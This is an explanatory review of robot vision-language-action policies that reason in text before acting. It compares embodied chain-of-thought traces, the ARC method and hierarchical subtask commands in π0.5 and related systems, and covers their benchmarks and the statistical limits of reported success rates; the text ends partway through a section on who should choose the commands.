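# Robot policies that reason in words before they act: embodied chain-of-thought and subtask prediction

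## How robot policies work and where reasoning enters them

A robot policy is a learned function that takes a robot's observations and an instruction and returns the robot's next action. For an arm on a tabletop, the observation is usually one or more camera images, sometimes with the joint angles, and the instruction is a sentence such as "put the corn in the bowl". Most policies map these inputs directly to actions. Some first produce an intermediate output, which may be a plan, the name of the current step, the positions of objects in the image, or a short command that another part of the system carries out. Researchers disagree about what that output should contain and whether the robot needs to produce it after training.

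### From a vision-language model to a robot policy

The usual starting point is a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text that answers in text. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, one per small patch. A projector maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, which reads them alongside the prompt and predicts its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned such models on robot recordings to output actions in the same format as words, and called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA). VLMs are attractive for this because of the data they were trained on. Even the largest robot datasets of the time held roughly 100,000 to a million examples, while a VLM has trained on billions of images and words and can tell a tulip from a rose before it is trained to control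 a robot.

The training method is imitation, also called behavioral cloning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while software records the image and the command at every step. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded command more probable, given the image and the instruction. In its basic form, this method uses no reward and no trial and error. The policy learns what a demonstrator did in similar situations, but the training objective doesn't include the demonstrator's reasons.

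*OpenVLA* (2024) describes the procedure for an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 demonstrations. Each action consists of seven numbers, which *SCALE* (2026) lists as the gripper's movement along x, y and z, its rotation in roll, pitch and yaw, and its state. The developers divided each number's range in the training data, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, into 256 equal bins. If sideways movements ran from −2 to +2 centimeters, each bin would be about 0.16 millimeters wide. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme movements from widening every bin.

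The bins must then be represented as tokens in the language model's vocabulary. Its tokenizer had only 100 spare slots, so the developers overwrote the 256 least-used tokens. At each control step, the network emits seven of these action tokens, software converts them back into numbers, and the arm moves. The training loss counts only the action tokens, so training does not reward the model for describing the scene or planning in words.

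### Action chunks and action heads

Generating seven tokens for every small movement is a slow way to control a robot in tasks such as folding laundry, so many newer models predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot executes before the next prediction. They often use an action head, a module attached to the VLM that outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens. *π0*, by Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), introduced the version that the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls the reference design. It adds a 300-million-parameter head, called an action expert, to a 3-billion-parameter VLM and predicts 50 actions at once.

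The head works by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind image generators. During training the developers blend a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1

The head learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise toward the demonstrated chunk. To act, it starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and takes ten steps along the predicted direction v, where o stands for everything the policy receives as input:

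A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o)

Different starting noise can lead to different chunks. This matters when demonstrators sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, because a head that regresses to a single value may steer between the two. Other models have adopted variations of this design. *CogACT2* (2026), for example, predicts 30 actions per chunk and can optionally output boxes around the target object. π0-FAST, a sibling of π0, still uses tokens and compresses a whole chunk into a short, variable-length string of them.

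An action head also changes how text and motion connect. OpenVLA would produce words and actions one after the other in the same sequence. In the model that *π*0.6* (2025) describes, the VLM writes the current subtask as text, but less often than the robot needs new actions. A separate head of 860 million parameters generates the motion using the VLM's internal activations.

### Where the reasoning trace enters

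Write o for the observation, l for the instruction and a for the action or chunk. A plain policy samples its action in one step:

a ~ p(a | o, l)

A reasoning policy first samples a reasoning trace z, the intermediate text for this one decision, and then an action that depends on it:

z ~ p(z | o, l), then a ~ p(a | z, o, l)

A model that emits tokens needs few changes to reason before it acts. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers put the reasoning trace's tokens before the action tokens in every training example and train on next-token prediction as before. The loss for an example then splits into two terms, −log p(z | o, l) and −log p(a | z, o, l). The first trains the network to write the trace, and the second trains it to act given the trace. Prompting alone usually does not make a VLA reason this way, so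 someone has to supply traces for the training data.

The second term still contains o and l, so the network receives the camera image and the instruction directly when it computes the action. If those two suffice to predict what the demonstrator did, the network can reach a low loss without using the trace z. In that case p(a | z, o, l) equals p(a | o, l) for any z, and the robot would print a sensible plan that has no effect on its movement. A network could also depend so heavily on the trace that one wrong word spoils the action. Only experiments can show where a given policy falls between these extremes.

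VLAs can disregard text. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, replaced the instruction with a blank and found that OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA, succeeded about as often as before on a suite of object-handling tasks and did noticeably worse only on the suite of long tasks. When they changed the target in the instruction, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success fell to nearly zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. The text in these tests came from the user, not the model, and the scenes were familiar enough that the policy could infer the task from them. The result therefore does not settle whether a policy would ignore its own reasoning trace, but it makes that possibility a practical concern.

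An older design leaves less room for this problem. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, in which a language model picks the next skill in words and a separately trained controller performs it. Each skill has a short description, such as "find a sponge". The language model scores how likely each description is as the next step toward the user's request, and a value function estimates the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state. The system multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, adds it to the list of steps taken and repeats until "done" scores highest. Without the value function, the language model might recommend a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that has none. The controller receives the skill's description but never the user's request, so that short description is its only instruction.

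Brohan and colleagues objected that the controllers in such systems gain nothing from what the large model learned on the web, so they put language and motion into one network, RT-2. They also tried RT-2 with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. This technique had already improved language models' results on complex problems. With it, RT-2 could work out that a rock would serve as an improvised hammer. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, extended the written reasoning to include object locations and the robot's own motion, which raised the output per step from OpenVLA's 7 tokens to about 350.

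### The test beds

Much of the real-robot evidence comes from one inexpensive arm, the WidowX 250. *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) contains 60,096 trajectories recorded on this arm across 24 environments, most of them toy kitchens, sinks and tabletops. People controlled the arm for 50,365 of these, and a scripted pick-and-place routine produced the other 9,731. The dataset covers 13 skills, from pushing objects to folding cloth, and crowd workers wrote the instructions afterward. The team arranged scenes that allowed many different tasks so that a policy could not guess the task from the picture. BridgeData V2 provides training data but no standard test. Research groups run their own trials on the arm, and success rates from two groups are rarely comparable even when the tasks sound alike.

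Simulators let researchers repeat the same test. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 130 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and was originally created to study robots that learn one task after another. It has three suites of ten tasks, of which one varies the spatial layout, one the objects and one the goal. The other 100 tasks mix all of these, with 90 short tasks, known as LIBERO-90, and 10 long ones. A program counts an attempt as successful when it meets every condition on a list, such as the bowl being on the plate. Training and test scenes are very similar, and *See What Matters* (2026) describes current scores on the original benchmark as highly saturated.

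LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark by Fei and colleagues, restores some of the difficulty with 10,030 tasks that vary the original ones along seven dimensions: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. In the tests that led to the benchmark, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose. Newer models do better. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% under camera changes and 66.0% under changed starting poses, so near-total failure on this benchmark is a weakness of particular older policies, not of VLAs in general.

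Neither LIBERO version requires much thought about the task, which is where reasoning should help. *VLABench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has 100 task categories designed to require it, using more than 2,000 simulated objects. In one, the robot has to know that the tulip is the national flower of the Netherlands. In another, it must infer from a rambling remark that somebody wants a cold cola. Sixty categories are primitive and forty are composite, with episodes averaging more than 500 time steps. The benchmark tests policies both on objects seen in training and on new categories of object. It also gives partial credit through a progress score, which by default gives 20% of the weight to choosing the right objects and receptacles and 80% to the share of steps completed. A robot that chooses correctly and then finishes two of four steps scores 0.6, whereas a plain success rate would count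 the attempt as a failure.

RoboLab-120 tests policies under conditions further from their training. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) took policies fine-tuned on DROID, a dataset recorded on real Franka arms, and ran them in a realistic simulator on 120 tasks (64 simple, 39 moderate and 17 complex). The best of the five policies, π0.5, completed 28.0% of its episodes overall and 13.5% on the complex tasks. With vague instructions, its overall rate dropped to 15.3%. Four of the policies also had scores from a real-world benchmark, and their order there matched their order in the simulator exactly. This is encouraging, but four policies are a small sample.

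### Reading a success rate

The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. Since each trial ends in a yes or a no, the sampling error follows from the number of trials n and the true rate p. A 95% interval extends roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

to either side of the measured rate. Near 50% success, Yang and colleagues put this at about ±30 percentage points for 10 trials and ±10 for 100. The same formula gives about ±20 for 25 trials, a common number in tests on real robots.

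Comparisons between two policies are even less certain, because both success rates have error. With 25 independent trials each, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 points, so 15 successes against 10 (60% against 40%) could easily be luck. With 100 trials each, the margin is still about 14 points. Testing both policies from matched starting positions can narrow it somewhat. These margins also leave out variation between training runs, and the same policy trained again from a different random start may score differently. Gains of five or ten points on a few dozen real-robot trials are therefore weak evidence unless other experiments support them.

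### Four views

Zawalski and colleagues have the robot write out its reasoning before it acts. A second approach, used in both *π*0.6* and SayCan, reduces the text to a short subtask command that one part of the system issues and another executes. In a third, developed by Chen and colleagues, the policy trains on reasoning traces but skips them when it controls the robot. A fourth replaces sentences with images, motion paths or hidden states (the network's internal vectors). Researchers disagree about what the intermediate step z should contain, how to label it across thousands of demonstrations, whether generating it at run time raises success enough to justify the delay, and whether a person can redirect the robot by editing it. The hardest questions are whether the robot does what its trace describes and whether the trace had any part in producing the action.

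## The view that a robot should write out its reasoning before each action

Zawalski and colleagues wanted chain-of-thought reasoning to help robots as it had helped language models. They compare ordinary robot policies to muscle memory, which works for practiced movements but not for every request. A person told to put the fruit on one plate and the vegetables on another would first work out which items are which, but a plain vision-language-action model (VLA) has no separate step for this.

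Prompting alone does little, because the open language models inside most VLAs are small and reason poorly unless trained to do so. The usual form of chain-of-thought, breaking a task into subtasks, also leaves out much of what a robot needs. When a robot has to pick up a cup, its list of subtasks can be correct even if the arm reaches for the wrong spot, because the list doesn't depend on where the cup is. Zawalski and colleagues therefore argue that a VLA has to "look carefully" as well as "think carefully". If the text includes the cup's position in the image, the network has to find the cup in the image to get that text right. Training on such text should teach the network to pick out the details that matter for moving the arm.

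This view gives language a larger role than SayCan does, where the language model only picks which skill to run. Zawalski and colleagues hold that written reasoning also helps during the movement, so one network should produce both the text and the action. Google DeepMind (2025) has also taken up the general idea. It presented its Gemini Robotics 1.5 models under the heading "Thinks before acting" and contrasted them with VLAs that translate an instruction or plan directly into movement.

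### The ECoT format

An ECoT trace has six fields, which the policy fills in from top to bottom before it outputs the action. The policy produced the trace below partway through a task. The wording is lightly condensed.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TASK | The instruction, rephrased | Put the mushroom in the white cup |
| PLAN | The steps of the whole task | Move to the mushroom; grasp it; go to the cup; release the mushroom inside |
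| SUBTASK | The current step, with a reason | The gripper already holds the mushroom and the cup comes next, so move to the cup |
| MOVE | The direction of motion, with a reason | The cup is below the arm, so move down |
| GRIPPER | The gripper's pixel position in the image | [111, 61] |
| OBJECTS | Names of visible objects, each with the corners of a box around it | White cup [124, 25, 176, 113]; wooden table, listed twice with nearly the same box |

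TASK and PLAN mostly require understanding the instruction. To choose the SUBTASK, the network also has to recognize how far the robot has got through the task; here, it already holds the mushroom. MOVE translates the subtask into one of 729 stock phrases, such as "move forward left" or "close gripper", and the last two fields refer to exact places in the image. The seven action tokens come right after the last field.

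The fields run from abstract to concrete because a language model generates each token using everything before it, so each field narrows the choices for the next. The seven numbers that specify the robot's action are much easier to predict from "move down", a gripper position and a box around the cup than from the instruction "put the mushroom in the white cup".

The drawback of this order is that the network writes MOVE before any coordinates, so GRIPPER and OBJECTS can influence the action but can't correct the stated direction. In the mushroom example, that direction was wrong, and a person overseeing the robot pointed out that the cup was in front of the gripper, not below it.

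Zawalski and colleagues chose the fields and their order by intuition and say that they did not explore the alternatives exhaustively. They trained one variant that placed the object boxes right after the plan and also predicted the gripper's next four positions. It succeeded in 60% of 106 trials, compared with 69% for the standard format. The gap could be due to chance, and the variant changed two things at once, so the result is weak evidence about the best order.

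The format is also rigid, because the policy fills in all six fields whether or not the situation calls for them. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that instead learns which kinds of reasoning predict successful control. It reports 28% gains in manipulation success over models that reason about every available element.

### The 2024 experiment

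Zawalski and colleagues used other AI models to add reasoning traces to BridgeData V2 and trained a 7-billion-parameter VLA on the annotated data. For the main comparison, they trained OpenVLA from the same base model on the same robot data, without the traces. The comparison is well controlled because the reasoning is the only intended difference between the two policies.

They also compared ECoT with Octo, a smaller generalist policy that does not start from a VLM, and with RT-2-X, a closed VLA with 55 billion parameters that was trained on data from ten additional robot datasets. Every policy controlled the same WidowX arm for 314 trials, half with a familiar camera view and half with an unfamiliar one.

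ECoT succeeded in 66% of trials in the familiar view, compared with 44% for OpenVLA. In the unfamiliar view, the rates were 64% and 30%. The average gain across the two views was 28 percentage points. With 157 trials per policy in each view, the margin of error on a difference is about 11 points, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance alone.

The gains were very uneven across types of task. The published percentages for individual tasks imply the following numbers of successes, with both camera views combined:

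| Type of task | OpenVLA | RT-2-X | ECoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 67 of 90 | 66 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Spatial relations ("the left container") | 19 of 88 | 14 of 88 | 45 of 88 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 19 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 46 of 80 |
| Unfamiliar instructions | 12 of 56 | 23 of 56 | 40 of 56 |

On tasks similar to the training data, written reasoning made little difference. On the other three types combined, it raised success from 50 to 131 of 224 trials. The muscle-memory argument predicts this pattern. In one instruction task, putting "the edible object" in a bowl, ECoT succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts and OpenVLA in 3. But written reasoning did not help on every new task. In the familiar view, OpenVLA put the mushroom in a tall cup in 80% of attempts and ECoT in 30%.

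To test whether "looking" mattered, the team trained another version that reasoned only about subtasks, without the fields tied to the image and the robot's state. It reached 48% in both camera views. That was 18 points better than OpenVLA in the unfamiliar view but only 4 points better in the familiar one, a difference well within chance. The full trace added another 18 points in the familiar view and 16 in the unfamiliar one. These results support the claim that grounded text does something a list of subtasks can't, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from MOVE, GRIPPER or OBJECTS.

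RT-2-X did worse than ECoT overall, succeeding in 47% of attempts in the familiar view and 48% in the unfamiliar one. But it was better at picking up unfamiliar objects such as a screwdriver or a measuring tape, succeeding in 80% of attempts in both views, compared with 50% for ECoT. It also placed a watermelon on a towel in 90% of attempts in the unfamiliar view, compared with 40% for ECoT. These figures are rough because each task had only ten attempts per view.

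One failed ECoT trial suggests why RT-2-X had the advantage. When asked for the screwdriver, the policy labeled a hammer as the screwdriver in its trace, and the arm reached for the hammer. Writing down an object's name and position does not help when the network can't recognize the object. RT-2-X is almost eight times as large, and its developers mixed web images and text into its robot training, which may have preserved more of its ability to recognize objects.

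A follow-up test gives this explanation some support. When Zawalski and colleagues mixed general image-and-text data into ECoT's training, success at picking up unfamiliar objects rose from 50% to 80%. The new policy also carried a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift in all four attempts, while the standard policy failed all four. But the extra data didn't improve overall success, which was 56% over 106 trials, compared with 69% for the standard version.

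The ECoT team designed the tasks itself and ran all its experiments on one type of robot arm. Other researchers have since re-examined the method, for example in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026).

### Transfer to other robots

The approach would be hard to extend to new robots if each one needed its own reasoning labels. Zawalski and colleagues tested whether labels for one robot could be enough. They started with the released OpenVLA model, which had learned from 27 robot datasets, and continued training it on the same mixture, adding reasoning traces only to the data from the WidowX robot. About 13% of the training examples had a trace.

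They then showed the model images of other robots and started its output with the word "TASK:". The model completed the trace, locating unfamiliar grippers, naming the objects around them and proposing plausible movements. In one image, the robot had already grasped a carrot, and the model correctly identified the next subtask as moving to the red bowl on the right. The researchers suggest that the model had learned general concepts of objects and positions from its earlier training on web images and could combine them with the new format.

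This shows that the ability to write traces can transfer, but the researchers could not run the model on those other robots, so they tested it on tasks for a Google robot in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates real robot setups. The traces contained more errors there than on real photographs of the same robot, and the model succeeded no more often than OpenVLA without reasoning. The researchers blame the simulator's artificial-looking images, and they may be right. Still, the study contains no case in which transferred reasoning made another robot more successful.

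Zawalski and colleagues also used the same model to test a way of obtaining an ECoT policy with less training. After 20,000 training steps, the new policy scored 54% over 106 trials, against 69% for the original, which took 80,000 steps. They say it nearly matched the original, but the difference is slightly larger than the margin of error.

### ARC: text about what the action should achieve

Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, make the strongest recent case for written reasoning, but start by criticizing the ECoT format. They fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA with a separate action expert, on ECoT-style traces and examined the expert's attention weights, which indicate how heavily it draws on each part of its input. The expert attended mostly to the image and little to the text, and the pattern was the same with plain subtask labels.

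Puthumanaillam and colleagues suspect that the action expert can do without the text because the image and instruction usually suffice to predict the plans, object lists and directions in it. They acknowledge that attention weights are only a diagnostic and do not prove that the text has no effect. They also tested a different model from Zawalski and colleagues' original ECoT policy, which used the same layers to produce both text and action tokens, so the criticism may not apply to that policy.

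Puthumanaillam and colleagues conclude that the text should explain why the next action is appropriate and what it should accomplish, and that a robot doesn't need a longer description of the scene or smaller subtasks. An ARC trace has seven parts: the current state, why that state matters, a possible consequence, the intended effect, the action, something to avoid, and whether the task is complete.

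Suppose a robot has to put a marker in a pot, and its gripper is holding the marker just in front of the opening. Before acting, the robot writes down the marker's position and notes that the next small movement will decide whether it goes in. It writes that it should center the marker and release it only above the opening, because the marker could hit the rim if released early. It also writes that the task is incomplete because the marker is still in the gripper.

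#### How the policy learns to use the trace

The team had AI models write such traces for about 75,000 existing DROID demonstrations and fine-tuned two policies on them, π0.5 and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. The latter is a world action model, which predicts future camera images together with actions. During training, each policy received the image, the instruction and the trace, and learned to reproduce the demonstrated action.

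For π0.5 this was not enough. When the researchers gave it contradictory traces for the same image, its predicted actions hardly changed. They therefore replaced about 5% of the traces with text that contradicted the demonstration, such as an instruction not to grasp the target, and added a penalty for predicting the demonstrated action anyway:

penalty = max(0, m − d)², with m = 0.3

Here d is the average distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions, on a normalized scale. If the predicted actions stay close to the demonstration despite the contradictory text, with d = 0.1, the penalty is 0.04. Once d reaches 0.3, the penalty is zero. This trains the policy to move differently when the text differs, without requiring a recorded demonstration of the alternative.

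However, the contradictory examples all follow one "do not grasp" template, so they teach the policy to react to that kind of text but not necessarily to every detail of a trace. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which has a larger language component, already responded to contradictory traces without the penalty, and adding it brought no measurable gain.

#### Who writes the trace at run time

ARC generates reasoning while the robot is working, using a separate and much larger VLM, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rather than the policy itself. The VLM receives the instruction and two current camera images and writes a paragraph of at most 900 characters. The policy reads this paragraph and produces the motion. Puthumanaillam and colleagues chose this arrangement because the policies' own language components were less reliable at writing reasoning traces than at using them.

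The VLM works in the background, and the policy uses the latest paragraph that passed a format check. In one recorded episode, a new paragraph arrived about once per second while the robot executed 15 actions per second. ARC therefore supports a looser version of the original view, in which written reasoning guides every action, but the robot does not pause to write a new trace each time, and separate networks do the reasoning and move the arm.

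ARC's reasoning text also differs from ECoT's, which Zawalski and colleagues grounded in pixel coordinates. ARC's prompt forbids digits and calls for phrases such as "slightly to the left", so the policy has to find the exact positions in the image.

#### Results

The main simulated tests were RoboLab-120, run with instructions at three levels of detail, and MolmoSpaces, another team's benchmark of nine types of manipulation task. All figures are success rates.

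| Test | π0.5 | π0.5 with ARC | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120, vague | 15.3% | 45.1% | 20.6% | 44.9% |
| RoboLab-120, default | 28.0% | 45.3% | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| RoboLab-120, specific | 28.1% | 45.0% | 39.7% | 51.2% |
| MolmoSpaces | 17.8% | 45.0% | 39.0% | 57.6% |

Each RoboLab-120 figure comes from 1,200 episodes, so sampling error can't explain the gains. Three of the researchers behind ARC also helped create RoboLab, but neither policy trained on the benchmark, and the improvement on MolmoSpaces is just as large.

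The gains are largest when the instruction is vague, presumably because the VLM can work out what the user wants and spell it out for the policy. But success still rose by 17 points for π0.5 and 11.5 for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with specific instructions, which leave much less to interpret. The trace therefore seems to help with carrying out the task as well as understanding it.

Another result suggests the same thing. When π0.5 with ARC used a single step to turn noise into an action chunk, its success rate was within 0.4 points of what the original policy reached with its usual ten steps. Puthumanaillam and colleagues suspect that a clear statement of the intended effect makes the action expert's task easier by leaving fewer plausible motions to choose from.

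The team also built RoboLab-Reasoning-50, a set of 50 simulated tasks that require inference, exploration or attention to exclusions. According to the project page for *ARC*, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy completed 61.0% of its episodes on these tasks with ARC, 50 percentage points more than without it. On 28 tasks of this kind with a real Franka arm, ARC raised π0.5's success rate from 9.5% to 91.7%, or from 8 to 77 successes in 84 attempts (three per task).

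The size of this jump reflects the choice of tasks. One required the robot to put the second-tallest object in a bowl, and another to move a carton and retrieve whatever was hidden behind it. A plain VLA has little chance of working out the target from instructions like these, while a large VLM often can. The real-robot result is good evidence that the complete system works, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning helps on ordinary tasks.

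#### What the baselines leave open

The baselines in these comparisons were the released versions of the two policies, which had trained on DROID and received only the plain instruction. The ARC versions had additional training on the same demonstrations, which for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy took 154 hours on 128 GPUs, and they received guidance from a 35-billion-parameter VLM during the test. They therefore differed from the baselines in the amount of training, the traces in the training data and the help at run time, all at once. This is a weaker design than the one from 2024, in which Zawalski and colleagues trained the baseline themselves.

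Puthumanaillam and colleagues also trained Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with plain instructions for 10,000 steps. The ARC version reached the same success rate with about 4.3 times fewer updates and then kept improving, so extra training alone does not explain the gain for that policy. They did not run the same comparison for π0.5, where most of the larger gains occurred. However, they trained π0.5 on different versions of the trace and found that the causal explanation and the concrete action complement each other, which suggests that the content of the text matters, not only its presence.

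In a control experiment, GPT-5.5 split each task into subtasks for the original π0.5, to test whether advice from a large model would be enough by itself. The control is limited because GPT-5.5 wrote its plan once at the start and never revised it. It also passed on instructions about single objects or hidden objects unchanged, so the policy got no help identifying the target on those tasks.

Replacing Qwen with other VLMs left ARC's success rate about the same, but the method still depends on the VLM reading the scene correctly. If the gripper blocks the camera's view, the VLM can mistake an uncertain grasp for a secure one and prompt the policy to move on. A policy trained to follow the text more closely is then more likely to act on that mistake. Puthumanaillam and colleagues list this risk among the method's main limitations.

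## The view that a robot should give itself short subtask commands

An ECoT policy rewrites its whole plan before every action, even though the plan changes far more slowly than the arm moves. While a robot carries a plate across a kitchen, its current step may be "put the plate in the sink" for several seconds. In a hierarchical system, a high-level policy therefore produces only a short command like this one and replaces it when the step changes. A low-level policy turns the command into motion.

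The argument for this split is that a robot can practice short steps more thoroughly than whole tasks. Nobody can record demonstrations of "clean the bedroom" for every arrangement of every bedroom, but most bedrooms call for steps such as "pick up the pillow", which a robot can practice many times in different places. If the high-level policy breaks an unfamiliar task into familiar steps, the low-level policy only has to carry out those steps.

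Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, add that the two levels can learn from different data. Recordings of simpler robots in other buildings can teach the low-level policy how to grasp a plate. They are less useful for teaching the high-level policy what to do next in a messy kitchen, but it can learn that from web images and text, and from the commands people give when they talk a robot through a chore. These other sources matter because recordings of the target robot are scarce. In the first phase of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework.

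### One decision in two steps

With o, l and a as before and z now standing for the command, the model that Black and colleagues describe works as follows:

z ~ p(z | o, l), then a ~ p(a | z, o)

An ECoT policy also computes its action from the user's instruction l. Here, the low-level policy used in the second step does not receive l, and neither do SayCan's controllers. This makes the subtask command harder to ignore, although the policy can still infer the task from the camera image when the scene suggests only one.

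The drawback is that the low-level policy doesn't receive any information the command leaves out. If a user asks for only the dirty plates and the command is "pick up the plate", the low-level policy can't determine which plates qualify. The high-level policy therefore has to include every relevant part of the request in the command.

Short steps alone also don't make a long task easy. Putting four dishes in a sink takes eight steps, four to pick them up and four to put them down. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds in about 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of attempts. If the robot can retry each failed step once, the figure rises to (1 − 0.05²)⁸ ≈ 98%. The high-level policy therefore also needs to look at the scene again and repeat steps that failed.

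### RT-H: commands for single movements

A command can be much more specific than "pick up the plate". *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a relative of RT-2 that gives itself commands such as "move arm forward", which its developers call language motions. Otherwise different tasks can share these commands. A robot moves its arm forward both to reach for a can and to push a drawer shut, so examples of one task can help with the other.

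RT-H prompts the model first for the skill the robot should use for the task, which the model outputs as a language motion, and then for the action. The second prompt includes both the task and the chosen motion, so RT-H keeps the user's instruction l in the second step, whereas π0.5 drops it. The instruction is hard to omit when commands are this fine-grained, because "move arm forward" doesn't identify the object the arm should reach.

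Belkhale and colleagues first trained the model on the same large vision-language dataset as RT-2. In the next phase, a quarter of the training samples were examples of the first question, a quarter were examples of the second, and half came from the original dataset, which presumably helped preserve the model's general knowledge.

A variant, RT-H-Joint, answers a single question with the motion and the action in one string. Its output is in effect a very short ECoT trace. When the model is asked two questions instead, its first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second, so a person can replace the motion phrase before the robot moves.

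But language motions expire quickly. An arm that reaches for a cup may move forward, move down, and close its gripper within a few seconds. The model therefore has to choose a new command far more often than it would with subtasks, which loses some of the savings that motivated short commands.

### Hi Robot and π0.5: from two networks to one

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses two networks for longer commands and open-ended requests. A VLM reads the request and chooses the next step, and a separate VLA carries it out. SayCan divided the work similarly but chose from a fixed list of skills.

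π0.5, from the same company, follows this approach with a single network that does both jobs. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the announcement of the model, describes it as "telling itself" which step to take. The subtask it writes then becomes the prompt for the low-level step, in which an action expert like π0's produces the next chunk, enough for one second of movement.

Black and colleagues compare this to chain-of-thought reasoning, with the difference that π0.5 chooses subtasks less often than it predicts actions. Its training has two phases. In the first, which lasts 280,000 steps, the model learns to predict text, object locations and actions, all in the form of tokens. The second phase lasts 80,000 steps and adds the action expert. The loss combines an error for the tokens with an error for the continuous motion:

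loss = token error + α × motion error

The weight α is 0 in the first phase and 10 in the second. The developers chose this order because action tokens make training faster and the action expert is faster at run time. Continuing to train on text in the second phase preserves the model's ability to write subtasks.

### One household task from instruction to motion

In one of the homes where Black and colleagues tested π0.5, a person told the robot to "put the items in the drawer". The robot had two arms on a wheeled base with an adjustable torso, and the home did not appear in its training data. The developers show the commands that the model produced at five points in the episode:

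| Command from the high-level step | What it adds to the user's request |
|---|---|
| Pull out the drawer | The drawer has to be open first |
| Pull out the top right drawer | Which drawer to use |
| Pick up tong | Which item to move |
| Put tong into drawer | Where this item goes |
| Push the top drawer | The drawer should be closed afterward |

The user didn't mention the tongs or the top right drawer, or ask the robot to close anything. The high-level step inferred all of this from the instruction and the images from four cameras: one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist.

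While the command is "pick up tong", the low-level step receives those three words, the images from the forward and wrist cameras, and the robot's current state, such as its joint angles, torso height and base speed. It does not receive the sentence about putting the items in the drawer. It predicts the next second of movement as 50 sets of 18 or 19 numbers, depending on the robot. These set target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and a target speed for the base. The low-level step repeats this with new images under the same command until the high-level step replaces "pick up tong" with "put tong into drawer".

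This division of labor can also fail. Black and colleagues report that the high-level step is sometimes easily distracted and has the robot open and close a drawer several times while putting things away. Each command may seem reasonable given the current image. But the model has little memory of its earlier actions, and the low-level step receives only the latest command, so neither step can easily detect the repetition.

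### How well π0.5 performs

Most tests of VLAs use scenes that closely resemble the training data. Black and colleagues instead ran all their experiments in three real homes and a set of mock kitchens and bedrooms, none of which the model had seen. The four tasks were putting dishes in the sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. Robots got partial credit. With the dishes, for example, they earned a point for each of the four items they picked up and another for each one they placed in the sink.

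In the standard comparison, each policy attempted each task ten times, for 40 attempts in total. The researchers alternated between policies so that gradual changes in the room would not favor one of them. In the real homes, where many tasks took two to five minutes, π0.5 succeeded consistently, and its scores were similar to those in the mock rooms. In the mock rooms, it did significantly better than π0 and an improved version of it, although all three had trained on the same robot recordings. However, neither version of π0 had trained on subtask labels or web data, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the hierarchy.

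A hierarchy also works only if the low-level policy obeys its commands. To test this, the researchers placed five objects on a kitchen counter and told the robot to move one of them to a drawer or sink. The target was always farther away than the others, and a robot that ignored the command would have chosen correctly only about 20% of the time. They repeated the test with kinds of object that were absent from the training data, including a funnel and a pair of safety goggles. Physical Intelligence published the following rates for the full model and for versions trained without some of the data:

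| Training data | Familiar kinds: chose the right object | Familiar kinds: also placed it correctly | New kinds: chose the right object | New kinds: also placed it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed arms in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

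The full model did better with new kinds of object than with familiar ones, probably because the new objects all went into a drawer, while the familiar ones were divided between a drawer and a sink. Comparisons between the rows are more informative. Web data made no difference with familiar objects but helped considerably with new ones. Recordings of other robots mattered in every column, which is consistent with the argument for splitting the two levels.

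In the work on ARC, the attention weights of a fine-tuned π0.5 suggested that its action expert made little use of subtask labels. However, a policy that ignored its command could not achieve an 86% success rate at picking the right object out of five. The command seems to matter when the scene leaves several options open, but it may matter much less once the gripper is closing on an object and the image alone shows what to do next.

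### Who should choose the commands

Black and colleagues also kept the low-level step of π0.5 fixed and changed what chose its commands. They tried GPT-4, giving it a task description and a list of the most common subtask labels. They also tried a human expert, whom they expected to set an upper limit on performance.

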